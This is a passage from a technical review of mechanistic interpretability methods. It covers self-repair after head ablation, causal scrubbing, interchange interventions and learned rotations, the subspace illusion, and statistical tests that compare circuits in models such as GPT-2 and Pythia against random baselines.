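Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, return to IOI with an exact account of the loss:

loss at the output = direct loss − reduced suppression − backup response − normalisation

When the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this, and changes in all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51. The remaining 0.14 or so came from normalisation.

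They then compared Pythia models of six sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated enough heads in each to cause a direct loss of 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Amount restored | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Loss at the output | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Suppression in an ordinary run | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model did slightly better after the removal than before it, while in the largest most of the damage remained. One reason is that the small model suppresses the right answer more strongly in an ordinary run, so there is more suppression to reduce. The trend also appeared in OPT, another family of models. At least for this task, removal tests understate a head's importance most in small models, which researchers have also studied most closely.

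Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on IOI steadily increased the self-repair of Name Mover Head 9.9, until the pattern changed abruptly.

None of these experiments shows whether backups switch on after a removal or were responding to the removed signal all along. A full removal can't settle this because it tests only one level of the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal by degrees in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In each of four language models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that account for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and a matching false one, and measured how much various later units contributed to the verdict.

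A unit that switches on only after a loss should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak enough, and then jump. Instead, most followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the ordinary signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing in an ordinary run, so it looks inactive, but it contributes 0.5 when the signal is gone. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

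This suggests that much of what looks like a special response to removal is a relationship already present in the ordinary run. It may also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, since zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by a different amount on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. This is compatible with the earlier 30%, because they swapped in the opposite signal, which need not shrink the residual stream as removal often does. But they studied only one task besides IOI, and they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

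In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in ordinary runs of five of seven model families. Each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, particularly in the first two thirds of the network. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output instead. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups in the IOI circuit.

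### Removal tests that allow for repair

The simplest remedy is to remove components together. For two components, a researcher can compare the loss from removing both with the sum of the losses from removing each alone:

interaction = loss from both − (loss from A + loss from B)

The interaction is 1 for the OR case, −1 for AND and 0 for ADDER. It is also 1 for the inactive backup, which the two single tests missed. A positive interaction therefore suggests that the components can replace each other.

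GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs. Testing every pair is manageable, but pairs aren't always enough. If a behaviour has three main heads and eight backups, removing one of each may change very little. A more practical method, which Wang and colleagues used, is to remove all the known heads first and then search for others that now matter. Because new backups may appear after each round, the researcher should continue until the behaviour is gone or no further removal makes a difference.

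She should also report the direct effect next to the total effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of repair, so she shouldn't dismiss the component as unimportant. But the direct effect can't replace the total effect, because it leaves out everything that passes through another head. The S-Inhibition Heads, for example, matter because they change where the Name Mover Heads attend.

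A researcher can test whether later components repair the damage from ablating a head by freezing them at their clean-run values. If freezing them raises the loss further, they were repairing the damage. Rushing and Nanda froze everything downstream except the normalisation factor to measure what normalisation contributes on its own. Gupta and colleagues froze only the heads that had responded to the ablation and let everything after them recompute. As a control, they froze heads that had barely responded. They found that the selected backup responses reduced the damage at every model size.

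The choice of which components to freeze matters, because if a researcher freezes every later head, she also blocks the route from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads and so hides the mechanism she wants to test. Freezing also creates combinations of activations that may never occur in an ordinary run. Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions close to ordinary activations, for example by avoiding zero ablation or by freezing the normalisation factor.

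### Whether a backup belongs in the circuit

Wang and colleagues include the eight Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. A critic could object that these heads do little on an ordinary IOI prompt, so they aren't needed to explain how the model arrives at "Mary". They take over only after an ablation, and an ablation can put the network in a state that no prompt would produce. McGrath and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that compensate for its loss.

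Some evidence suggests that the backups are more than a by-product of ablation. Rushing and Nanda report that, on more general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backup heads began to copy names, so both groups seem to respond to the same input. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first one to do it signals to later heads that the task is done. They call this speculative, and note that Induction Heads and Previous Token Heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

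Whether the backup heads belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to predict. If the claim is about which heads produce the answer in an ordinary run, the researcher can leave the backups out and should test the claim by measuring direct effects. If the claim is about which heads she must remove to stop the behaviour, or if the circuit has to pass the completeness test, she should include them. The Negative Name Mover Heads belong in the circuit either way, because they already lower the score in an ordinary run.

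A circuit description is clearest when it lists the backups separately and gives the condition under which they act, as in "Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the name; if they are ablated, these eight heads take over." The claim about the backups needs its own test, done by removing heads together. It should also specify the prompts, since a backup that works on familiar sentences may fail on unfamiliar ones.

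## Testing the claimed computation by swapping values between inputs

A circuit can pass sufficiency and necessity tests even if the explanation of what its parts compute is wrong. Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher claims that unit A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B checks the second, unit C does nothing, and unit D outputs whether either check succeeded. In fact, A checks the second number and B checks the first. Running A, B and D alone would preserve the behaviour, and removing them would destroy it, so neither test would reveal her mistake.

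She can find it by testing what she claims about each unit. If A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this idea into a general method.

### How causal scrubbing works

The researcher writes her hypothesis as a second graph, whose nodes compute simple features such as "the first number is greater than 3". She matches each node to a node in the network. If she leaves a network node unmatched, she is claiming that it doesn't matter for the behaviour. She doesn't have to say how an activation encodes a feature. Her hypothesis implies only that two inputs are equivalent at a node when they give its feature the same value.

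Causal scrubbing then makes as many replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in one run, working backwards from the output. For each matched node, it draws a random input that gives the node's feature the required value, then does the same for the nodes that feed into it. An unmatched node gets its activation from a random input with no such requirement.

For the input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "yes", the draws might be as follows.

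| Node | What the drawn input must satisfy | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | First or second number greater than 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | First number greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 7, 7) |
| B | Second number not greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (3, 2, 8) |
| C | Nothing | (7, 5, 3) |

Under the hypothesis, A uses only the first number, so the algorithm keeps the 4 and takes the other two numbers from another random input. A might then receive (4, 1, 9). B likewise keeps its 2 and might receive (0, 2, 6). If the hypothesis were right, A would output "yes", B would output "no", and D would still output "yes". But A actually uses the 1 and B uses the 0, so both output "no" and the network's output is wrong.

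Over many such runs, the errors raise the network's loss, which is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability.

The score is the share of loss recovered, normalised in the same way as faithfulness. It is 100% if the replacements leave the average loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it to a baseline. The baseline is the loss when the relevant connection is broken, for example by shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs.

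A hypothesis that every node depends on every detail of the input allows no replacements, so it scores 100% without explaining anything, just as a circuit that contains the whole network does.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer with three layers and two heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(()())", or unbalanced, like "())(". According to the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and head 2.1 checks that the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones when counted from right to left.

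| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, and how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| The same as the first row, and how head 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| All of the above | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and can be wrong in more ways. A single run of the last test combined activations from up to 51 inputs. Redwood Research concludes that the hypothesis is subtly incorrect, because it either misses some routes or describes some features imprecisely.

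The 72% looks less impressive next to a simple guess. The ordinary model's loss was 0.0003, the shuffled baseline's was 4.30 and the scrubbed model's was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57 and recover 87% on the same scale. The 72% doesn't mean that 72% of the explanation is correct. The researchers still consider the result meaningful, because scrubbing leaves the model very confident and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

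A nearly correct feature can also score well. An earlier version of the hypothesis left out the check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, but it still recovered 88%, compared with 93% for the corrected version. Researchers could not have told from the 88% score alone that a check was missing.

### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads, which continue "A B … A" with "B". On the standard account, an induction head's query comes only from the current token, its key only from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and its value only from the token it attends to.

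The experiments in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. The researchers selected text on which induction would often help. Replacing the outputs of the model's two induction heads with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers. The researchers scrubbed the query, key and value inputs separately, then all three together.

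| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First-layer heads also contribute through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads also keep their full effect on queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of these heads affect only queries, as if attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

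The standard account is roughly right about the value but misses about half of what the query does. One reason is that the induction heads seem to match several tokens in a row instead of one. Three of the first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Their attention patterns vary from text to text, but their output is nearly the same as if they attended to the current token itself. The last hypothesis uses this to make a more specific claim than the one before it, and scores five percentage points lower.

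These hypotheses specify which routes carry useful information, but unlike the parenthesis hypothesis, they don't reduce that information to a simple feature. The 86% is therefore stronger evidence about how information reaches the induction heads than about what that information represents.

Variengien, who helped find the IOI circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it. The test fed routes outside the circuit a sentence with the same template but random names, and kept the MLP layers active. A *Causal Scrubbing* co-author has described the results as mediocre.

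### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always agree in the dataset. If all the strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and no others, started with an opening one, no replacement would show which property a head checks. The researcher needs inputs on which the two features differ.

As with ordinary faithfulness, the score can also rise if the hypothesis leaves out components that make the right answer less likely, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Because the score compares average losses, errors on different inputs can offset each other.

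Errors can cancel within a single run as well. Suppose two units add the same error to the output, +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Together they add +2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If the hypothesis allows the algorithm to take the two units' values from different inputs, their errors cancel half the time and the average falls to 2. The scrubbed network is then less noisy than the real one, which makes the hypothesis look better than it is.

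Something similar happened in the parenthesis experiments, where one version of the hypothesis for head 2.1 drew a separate input for each position and recovered 77%. A more specific version also drew parts of the activation at each position from different inputs, which raised the score to 84%. The researchers don't accept this as an improvement, because head 2.1 outputs "unbalanced" if there is evidence of imbalance at any position, and mixing inputs within a position weakens stray evidence. They propose adding an adversary who may make the hypothesis more specific, or require parts to come from the same input, in whatever way affects the result most.

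Causal scrubbing also has practical limits. It only swaps activations whose features are exactly equal, so it can't treat 0.501 and 0.502 as the same value of a continuous feature. It also requires another suitable input in the dataset, and there may be none if a hypothesis depends on particular names at several exact positions. Because the algorithm follows every route from the output to the input separately, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

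The authors were also unsure how to interpret intermediate scores. A few months later, one of them wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. He or she proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later review, the same author wrote that the team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor scores.

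### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. An interchange intervention can make a replacement that should change the answer, and the claimed algorithm predicts the new answer. The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that always adds three numbers correctly. Its correct answers don't show how it computes the sum.

Suppose the claim is that a network computes (x + y) + z and that a particular unit holds x + y. On the base input 1, 2, 3, the claimed algorithm computes 3 + 3 = 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6, it computes 9 + 6 = 15. The researcher copies the unit's activation from the source run into the base run. If the unit holds x + y, the network should now compute 9 + 3 = 12.

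An output of 12 supports the claim, but this pair of inputs can't rule out some close alternatives. Each number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so swapping the sum of any two numbers gives 12. With a source such as 4, 6, 10, the output would depend on which two numbers were summed.

| What the unit holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
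| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap / pairs tested

When a task has only two possible answers, the claimed algorithm predicts that many swaps will leave the answer unchanged, and a unit that does nothing will pass all of these tests. The accuracy is easier to interpret if researchers also report it for only the pairs whose answer should change. The Stanford AI Lab notes that models can have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy, which means they get the right answers without fully following the claimed algorithm.

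The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A function τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

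for every intervention the researcher considers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and intervening on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues show that an abstraction of this kind simplifies the network in three ways. It can leave out variables, such as a unit that isn't used in the addition. It can merge several variables into one, such as a group of units that together represent x + y. It can also merge values, by treating the activations for 1 + 2 and 0 + 3 as the same because both represent 3. Geiger and colleagues describe many other tests in the same terms, including ablation, path patching and causal scrubbing.

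An interchange test usually compares only the final outputs, which is a weaker check than the equation requires. Even 100% accuracy doesn't show that all the intermediate variables match. For example, if the claimed algorithm includes an extra calculation that never affects the answer, accuracy could be 100% even though the network doesn't perform that calculation.

### Variables spread over many units

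Choosing which unit to patch is often the hardest part, because a large model has so many units and groups of units that might hold a variable. The Stanford AI Lab suggests narrowing the search with probes and measures of each unit's contribution, then testing the candidates with interchange interventions.

But the variable may not occupy separate units at all. Suppose s = x + y, and two units hold

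h₁ = 0.6s − 0.8z and h₂ = 0.8s + 0.6z

The network's output is −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals s + z. The units h₁ and h₂ hold −0.6 and 4.2 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 0.6 and 10.8 on the source input (4, 5, 6). Patching h₁ gives an output of 5.76, patching h₂ gives 15.24, and patching both gives 15. None of these is the predicted 12, although s can be computed exactly from the two units together.

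Rotating the coordinates solves this problem. The combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals s, and −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals z. The researcher computes both combinations for each input, replaces s = 3 with s = 9, keeps z = 3, and rotates back. Now h₁ is 3.0, h₂ is 9.0, and the output is 12.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. If R is the rotation, h_base and h_source are the activations on the two inputs, and the variable is to occupy k dimensions, the patched activation is

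Rᵀ [ first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base ]

Gradient descent adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that she didn't use to learn R.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds. Algorithms that compared the price with the bounds matched the model well, while one that measured the price's distance from the middle of the range matched it less well. Comparing several algorithms is more informative than reporting a single accuracy because it shows that the learned rotation couldn't make every algorithm fit equally well.

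### The subspace illusion

A rotation can find a direction that changes the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input x.

| Unit | Ordinary value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
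| 3 | x | 1 |

Only unit 3 contributes to the output. Unit 1 holds x but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect it but is 0 for every input. Suppose the researcher patches the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally, using x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The sum of units 1 and 2 is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so patching along this direction adds 2 to each unit. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

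This is what she would expect if the direction carried x to the output. In fact, the patch took the difference between the inputs from a unit that the network ignores and used it to activate a normally dormant pathway. Patching units 1 and 2 completely would have revealed this, because they would then hold 5 and 0 and the output would stay at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Patching a direction in an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads changed the model's preference between the names, but patching the whole layer didn't. They found similar cases in factual recall. They also describe a direction for the position of the names that fits what researchers already knew about the IOI circuit, and they don't reject the method altogether.

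Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The first objection matters because a natural test for an illusion is to remove the part of a direction that later layers ignore and see whether the patch still works. The addition network shows how this test can reject a correct account. Suppose one unit holds x + y, another holds z, and the output adds them. Patching the first unit from the input 4, 5, 6 into the input 1, 2, 3 gives 12, as predicted. But the output depends only on the total of the two units, so it ignores any change that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. If the researcher removes this ignored part from the patch, the patch replaces the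 total and the output is 15, even though the first unit does hold x + y.

A failed check of this kind is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove an illusion. It is a stronger sign of an illusion if patching the direction has a large effect while patching the whole component has almost none, or if patching produces an activation that never occurs on real inputs, such as a 2 in a unit that is otherwise always 0. Prior evidence about the location also helps. For example, a direction in the output of the S-Inhibition Heads is more credible than one in an arbitrary layer, because other experiments have shown that the Name Mover Heads depend on those heads.

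### When the map does the computation

A rotation only changes the coordinates used to describe the activations. A more flexible map, such as a second neural network, could find variables that the model encodes non-linearly, but it could also carry out the claimed computation itself.

Suppose an early layer stores the three numbers but hasn't added any of them. A flexible map could read 1, 2, 3 from the base activation and 4, 5, 6 from the source activation. It could compute x + y = 9 for the source, combine this with z = 3 from the base, and write back the activation that normally represents 4, 5, 3. The rest of the network would add these numbers and output 12. The swap would succeed even though the layer never held x + y as a separate result.

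Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) generalise this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so each activation contains enough information to identify its input. In their experiments, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI with randomly initialised language models. These models couldn't do the task, so the accuracy can't have come from a mechanism learned for it.

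The result shows that interchange tests rely on an assumption about how networks encode information, though it doesn't make every such test meaningless. Most researchers use linear maps because they expect networks to represent features as directions. If a linear map fails and a non-linear one succeeds, the network may encode the variable non-linearly, or the map may have computed the variable itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

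Even a linear map can be too permissive. In the addition example, a rotation could also appear to find x + y in the layer that only stores the inputs, because a sum is a linear combination of them. A variable such as "x and y are equal" would be harder to create this way. The researcher therefore has to choose a restriction that suits the claimed computation.

She can make the test more demanding by fixing the type of map and the number of dimensions before she sees the results. She should then fit the same type of map to a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the copy reaches a similar accuracy, the result is little evidence of what the trained network learned. She can also fit the map to rival algorithms, particularly ones that give the same answers as the claimed algorithm on ordinary inputs but different answers after a swap. For IOI, she could learn the map on some names and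 test it on others, so that memorising individual sentences wouldn't be enough to score well.

Causal scrubbing avoids the problem of an overly flexible map because it exchanges whole activations and doesn't fit a map. But it can't separate two variables in one activation unless the researcher first specifies how to split it. An interchange test on a whole head has the same advantage and limitation. If the claim is that a head carries a single variable, it makes sense to start with this test and learn a rotation only if the swap also changes something that should have stayed the same.

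## Comparing the result with random subgraphs and with sampling error

Suppose a circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. That score is less impressive if random sets of heads of the same size recover 80%, and less certain if another sample of prompts would have given 70%. A researcher therefore needs a random baseline to judge whether the score is unusual, and an error bar to judge how much it depends on the sample of prompts.

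*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer with 16 attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that form in high-energy collisions. A circuit of six heads reached an AUC of 0.953. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. But 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of them matched or beat the circuit. The circuit is better than most random sets, but much of its score reflects redundancy in the model. Sixteen heads have only 8,008 subsets of six, so a researcher could test them all and find the circuit's exact rank. GPT-2 small has far too many subsets for this, so a researcher has to rely on a sample.

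### Three strict tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five statistical tests for circuits. Each test starts from a null hypothesis and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level α, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.05.

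Equivalence, independence and minimality are the strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

| P(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < ε

With ε = 0.1, as in their experiments, the circuit should score higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The statistic is how far the circuit's share of higher scores on the sampled prompts is from 1/2. This test needs no random circuits. It counts how often the circuit scores higher but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit fails if it scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt but passes if it alternates between 3 above and 3 below.

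The null hypothesis of the independence test is that, after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score is statistically independent of the full model's score across prompts. The statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. To get a p-value, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the model's scores among the prompts and counts how often the shuffled data have a higher HSIC than the real data. This test doesn't use random circuits either, and it doesn't check whether removing the circuit lowers the score. If the remaining network scored 3.5 on every prompt, its score would be independent of the model's, so the circuit would pass even though the behaviour survived.

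For minimality, Shi and colleagues measure the effect of removing an edge e from the circuit as

δ(e) = average of | score of the circuit − score of the circuit without e |

They then need to know how large this effect is for an edge that doesn't matter. To find out, they add a random path from input to output that contains at least one new edge, choose one of the new edges at random, and measure the effect of removing it. They assume that a path chosen at random contributes nothing. The null hypothesis for each edge is

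P( δ(e) > δ(random added edge) ) > q*

where q* is a chosen quantile, here 0.9. The statistic is the share of random added edges whose effect is smaller than that of e. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random edges for each of the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for each of the others. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that e is unnecessary, and a circuit passes only if this happens for none of its edges.

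Wang and colleagues' original minimality criterion involves searching for other components to remove first. This test skips that search, which makes it much easier to run, but an edge that matters only when another is missing will look unnecessary.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two are in networks that the Tracr compiler produced from short programs, one for reversing a sequence and one for the X-Proportion task. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer attention-only transformer, and the docstring circuit from a four-layer one. The IOI and greater-than circuits are both in GPT-2 small. The table includes test statistics and p-values from their appendix.

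| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit scored higher) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

The equivalence column has no share for the compiled circuits because they always tie with the full model. Shi and colleagues count them as passing because the null hypothesis is true by construction.

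The docstring circuit's pass on the minimality test is doubtful. According to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges had a significantly larger effect than the randomly added edges, and only the induction and compiled circuits passed.

To see how much the failures on minimality matter, Shi and colleagues removed edges from the circuits, starting with those that had the smallest effect. The greater-than circuit lost about 50% of its edges and the IOI circuit about 20% without becoming noticeably less faithful. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell during the removal, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

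### Why keeping a null hypothesis is weak evidence

A circuit passes the strict tests when the researcher fails to reject the null hypothesis. This can happen because the null hypothesis is true, or because she has too little data to detect that it is false.

Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on only 20% of prompts. If a researcher tests 10 prompts and the circuit does better on 2, the equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.18, so the circuit passes. If she tests 100 prompts and it does better on 20, the p-value is below 0.0001, so it fails. Testing fewer prompts therefore makes it easier for the same circuit to pass.

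The induction circuit's p-value of 0.669 doesn't establish that removing the circuit leaves no relevant information behind. Its dataset contains only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns that failing to reject a null hypothesis is not a test of equivalence.

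A researcher who wants positive evidence of equivalence can reverse the null hypothesis. She then assumes that the circuit's share of wins lies outside the range from 40% to 60%, and needs data to reject that assumption. At a significance level of 0.05, winning on 50 of 100 prompts would be enough to reject it, but winning on 5 of 10 wouldn't, so testing too few prompts would make the circuit less likely to pass.

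### Beating random circuits

A good circuit should contradict the null hypotheses of the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, so passing these tests is stronger evidence. The tests are also more flexible, because the researcher chooses which random circuits to use as the baseline.

For sufficiency, let F(C) be the average squared difference between the score of circuit C and that of the full model, so lower is better. The null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit C* is more faithful than a random circuit R with a probability of at most q*:

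P( F(C*) < F(R) ) ≤ q*

Shi and colleagues build a random circuit by starting with an empty one and adding random paths from the input to the output until it has at least a chosen number of edges. Adding whole paths makes the baseline harder to beat, because a few hundred edges drawn separately from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would include few complete paths, if any, and almost any connected circuit could outperform them.

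The statistic is the share of random circuits that the candidate beats. They drew 100 random circuits and set q* to 0.9. If the candidate's true chance of beating each one were exactly 0.9, its number of wins would follow a binomial distribution, and the p-value for w wins would be

Σ C(100, k) · 0.9^k · 0.1^(100 − k), for k from w to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k circuits from 100.

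| Random circuits beaten, out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.58 |
| 94 | 0.12 |
| 95 | 0.058 |
| 96 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.00003 |

The candidate must therefore beat at least 96 of the 100. Beating 95 suggests that its true chance of beating a random set is above 0.9, but a circuit with a true chance of exactly 0.9 would do this well about 6% of the time. The jet classifier's circuit beat 192 of 200 random sets, and the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.001 for q* = 0.9 but about 0.33 for q* = 0.95. We can therefore be confident that it beats more than 90% of random sets, but not that it beats more than 95%.

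Random circuits can also be larger than the candidate. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits with 90%. The second result is less remarkable than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size can easily lack something important. If a behaviour needs 20 particular edges and each has an independent 90% chance of being included, all 20 are present only 12% of the time.

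A random circuit that contains the whole candidate should do about as well as the candidate. If 20% of random circuits contain it, Shi and colleagues would therefore set q* no higher than 0.8. They also compared the share of random circuits that contained each candidate with the share that matched its faithfulness. The two shares should be equal if the candidate is exactly what the model needs, and they were closer for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit.

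### Choosing a fair baseline

A comparison with random circuits can mislead if it mixes circuits of different sizes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the IOI circuit under thousands of combinations of settings and converted each result into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed". Across all sizes, the statements differed in 73% of pairs of discovered circuits and 68% of pairs of random ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the figures were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Mixing sizes had made random circuits look more consistent than discovered ones because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every head and MLP layer, and so always produce the same statement.

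Matching random circuits only by number of edges may not be enough. A circuit made mostly of late heads could beat them because late heads have more direct influence on the output. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* therefore matches its random controls by layer as well as size.

Even a fair comparison with random circuits is easy to pass, because most random subgraphs of a large network are very poor explanations. Two random IOI circuits with 200 edges would share about 0.3% of their edges. The circuits in Mahale's study shared 14% on average, about 45 times the level expected by chance, but most of the edges in a typical pair still differed. Mahale concludes that beating chance shows little at this scale.

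### When removing everything does less damage

Partial necessity compares removing the candidate with removing a random circuit. If F(M \ C) is the average squared difference between the full model's score and its score after the removal of C, the null hypothesis is

P( F(M \ C*) > F(M \ R) ) ≤ q*

The statistic is the share of random circuits whose removal does less damage than removing the candidate, and the same binomial calculation gives the p-value. The induction, docstring, IOI and greater-than circuits all passed when Shi and colleagues built random circuits of the candidate's size using only paths from the candidate's complement. The docstring circuit failed when they drew paths from the whole model, which allowed random circuits to share edges with the candidate.

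They then made the random circuits larger, expecting that removing more edges would eventually do more damage than removing the candidate circuit. For IOI and greater-than, this never happened, and even removing the entire model did less damage than removing the candidate circuit.

The replacement values seem to be responsible. For these two tasks, Shi and colleagues used activations from a matched corrupted prompt, so removing the entire model produces the output for that prompt. In the IOI experiment, the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, so the output should not strongly favour either "Mary" or "John". Removing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, and the remaining components can push the output towards the wrong name. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5, a removal that brings it to 0 has a squared gap of 12.25, while one that brings it to −1 has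 a squared gap of 20.25 and so counts as more damaging, although it removes less information.

With zero ablation, the pattern disappeared, and the candidate's advantage shrank steadily as the random circuits grew. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit can't establish its quality by itself, particularly when its activations are replaced with activations from matched prompts. A researcher can check for this problem by also removing the entire model as a baseline. If that does less damage than removing the circuit, a large removal effect doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the behaviour needs.

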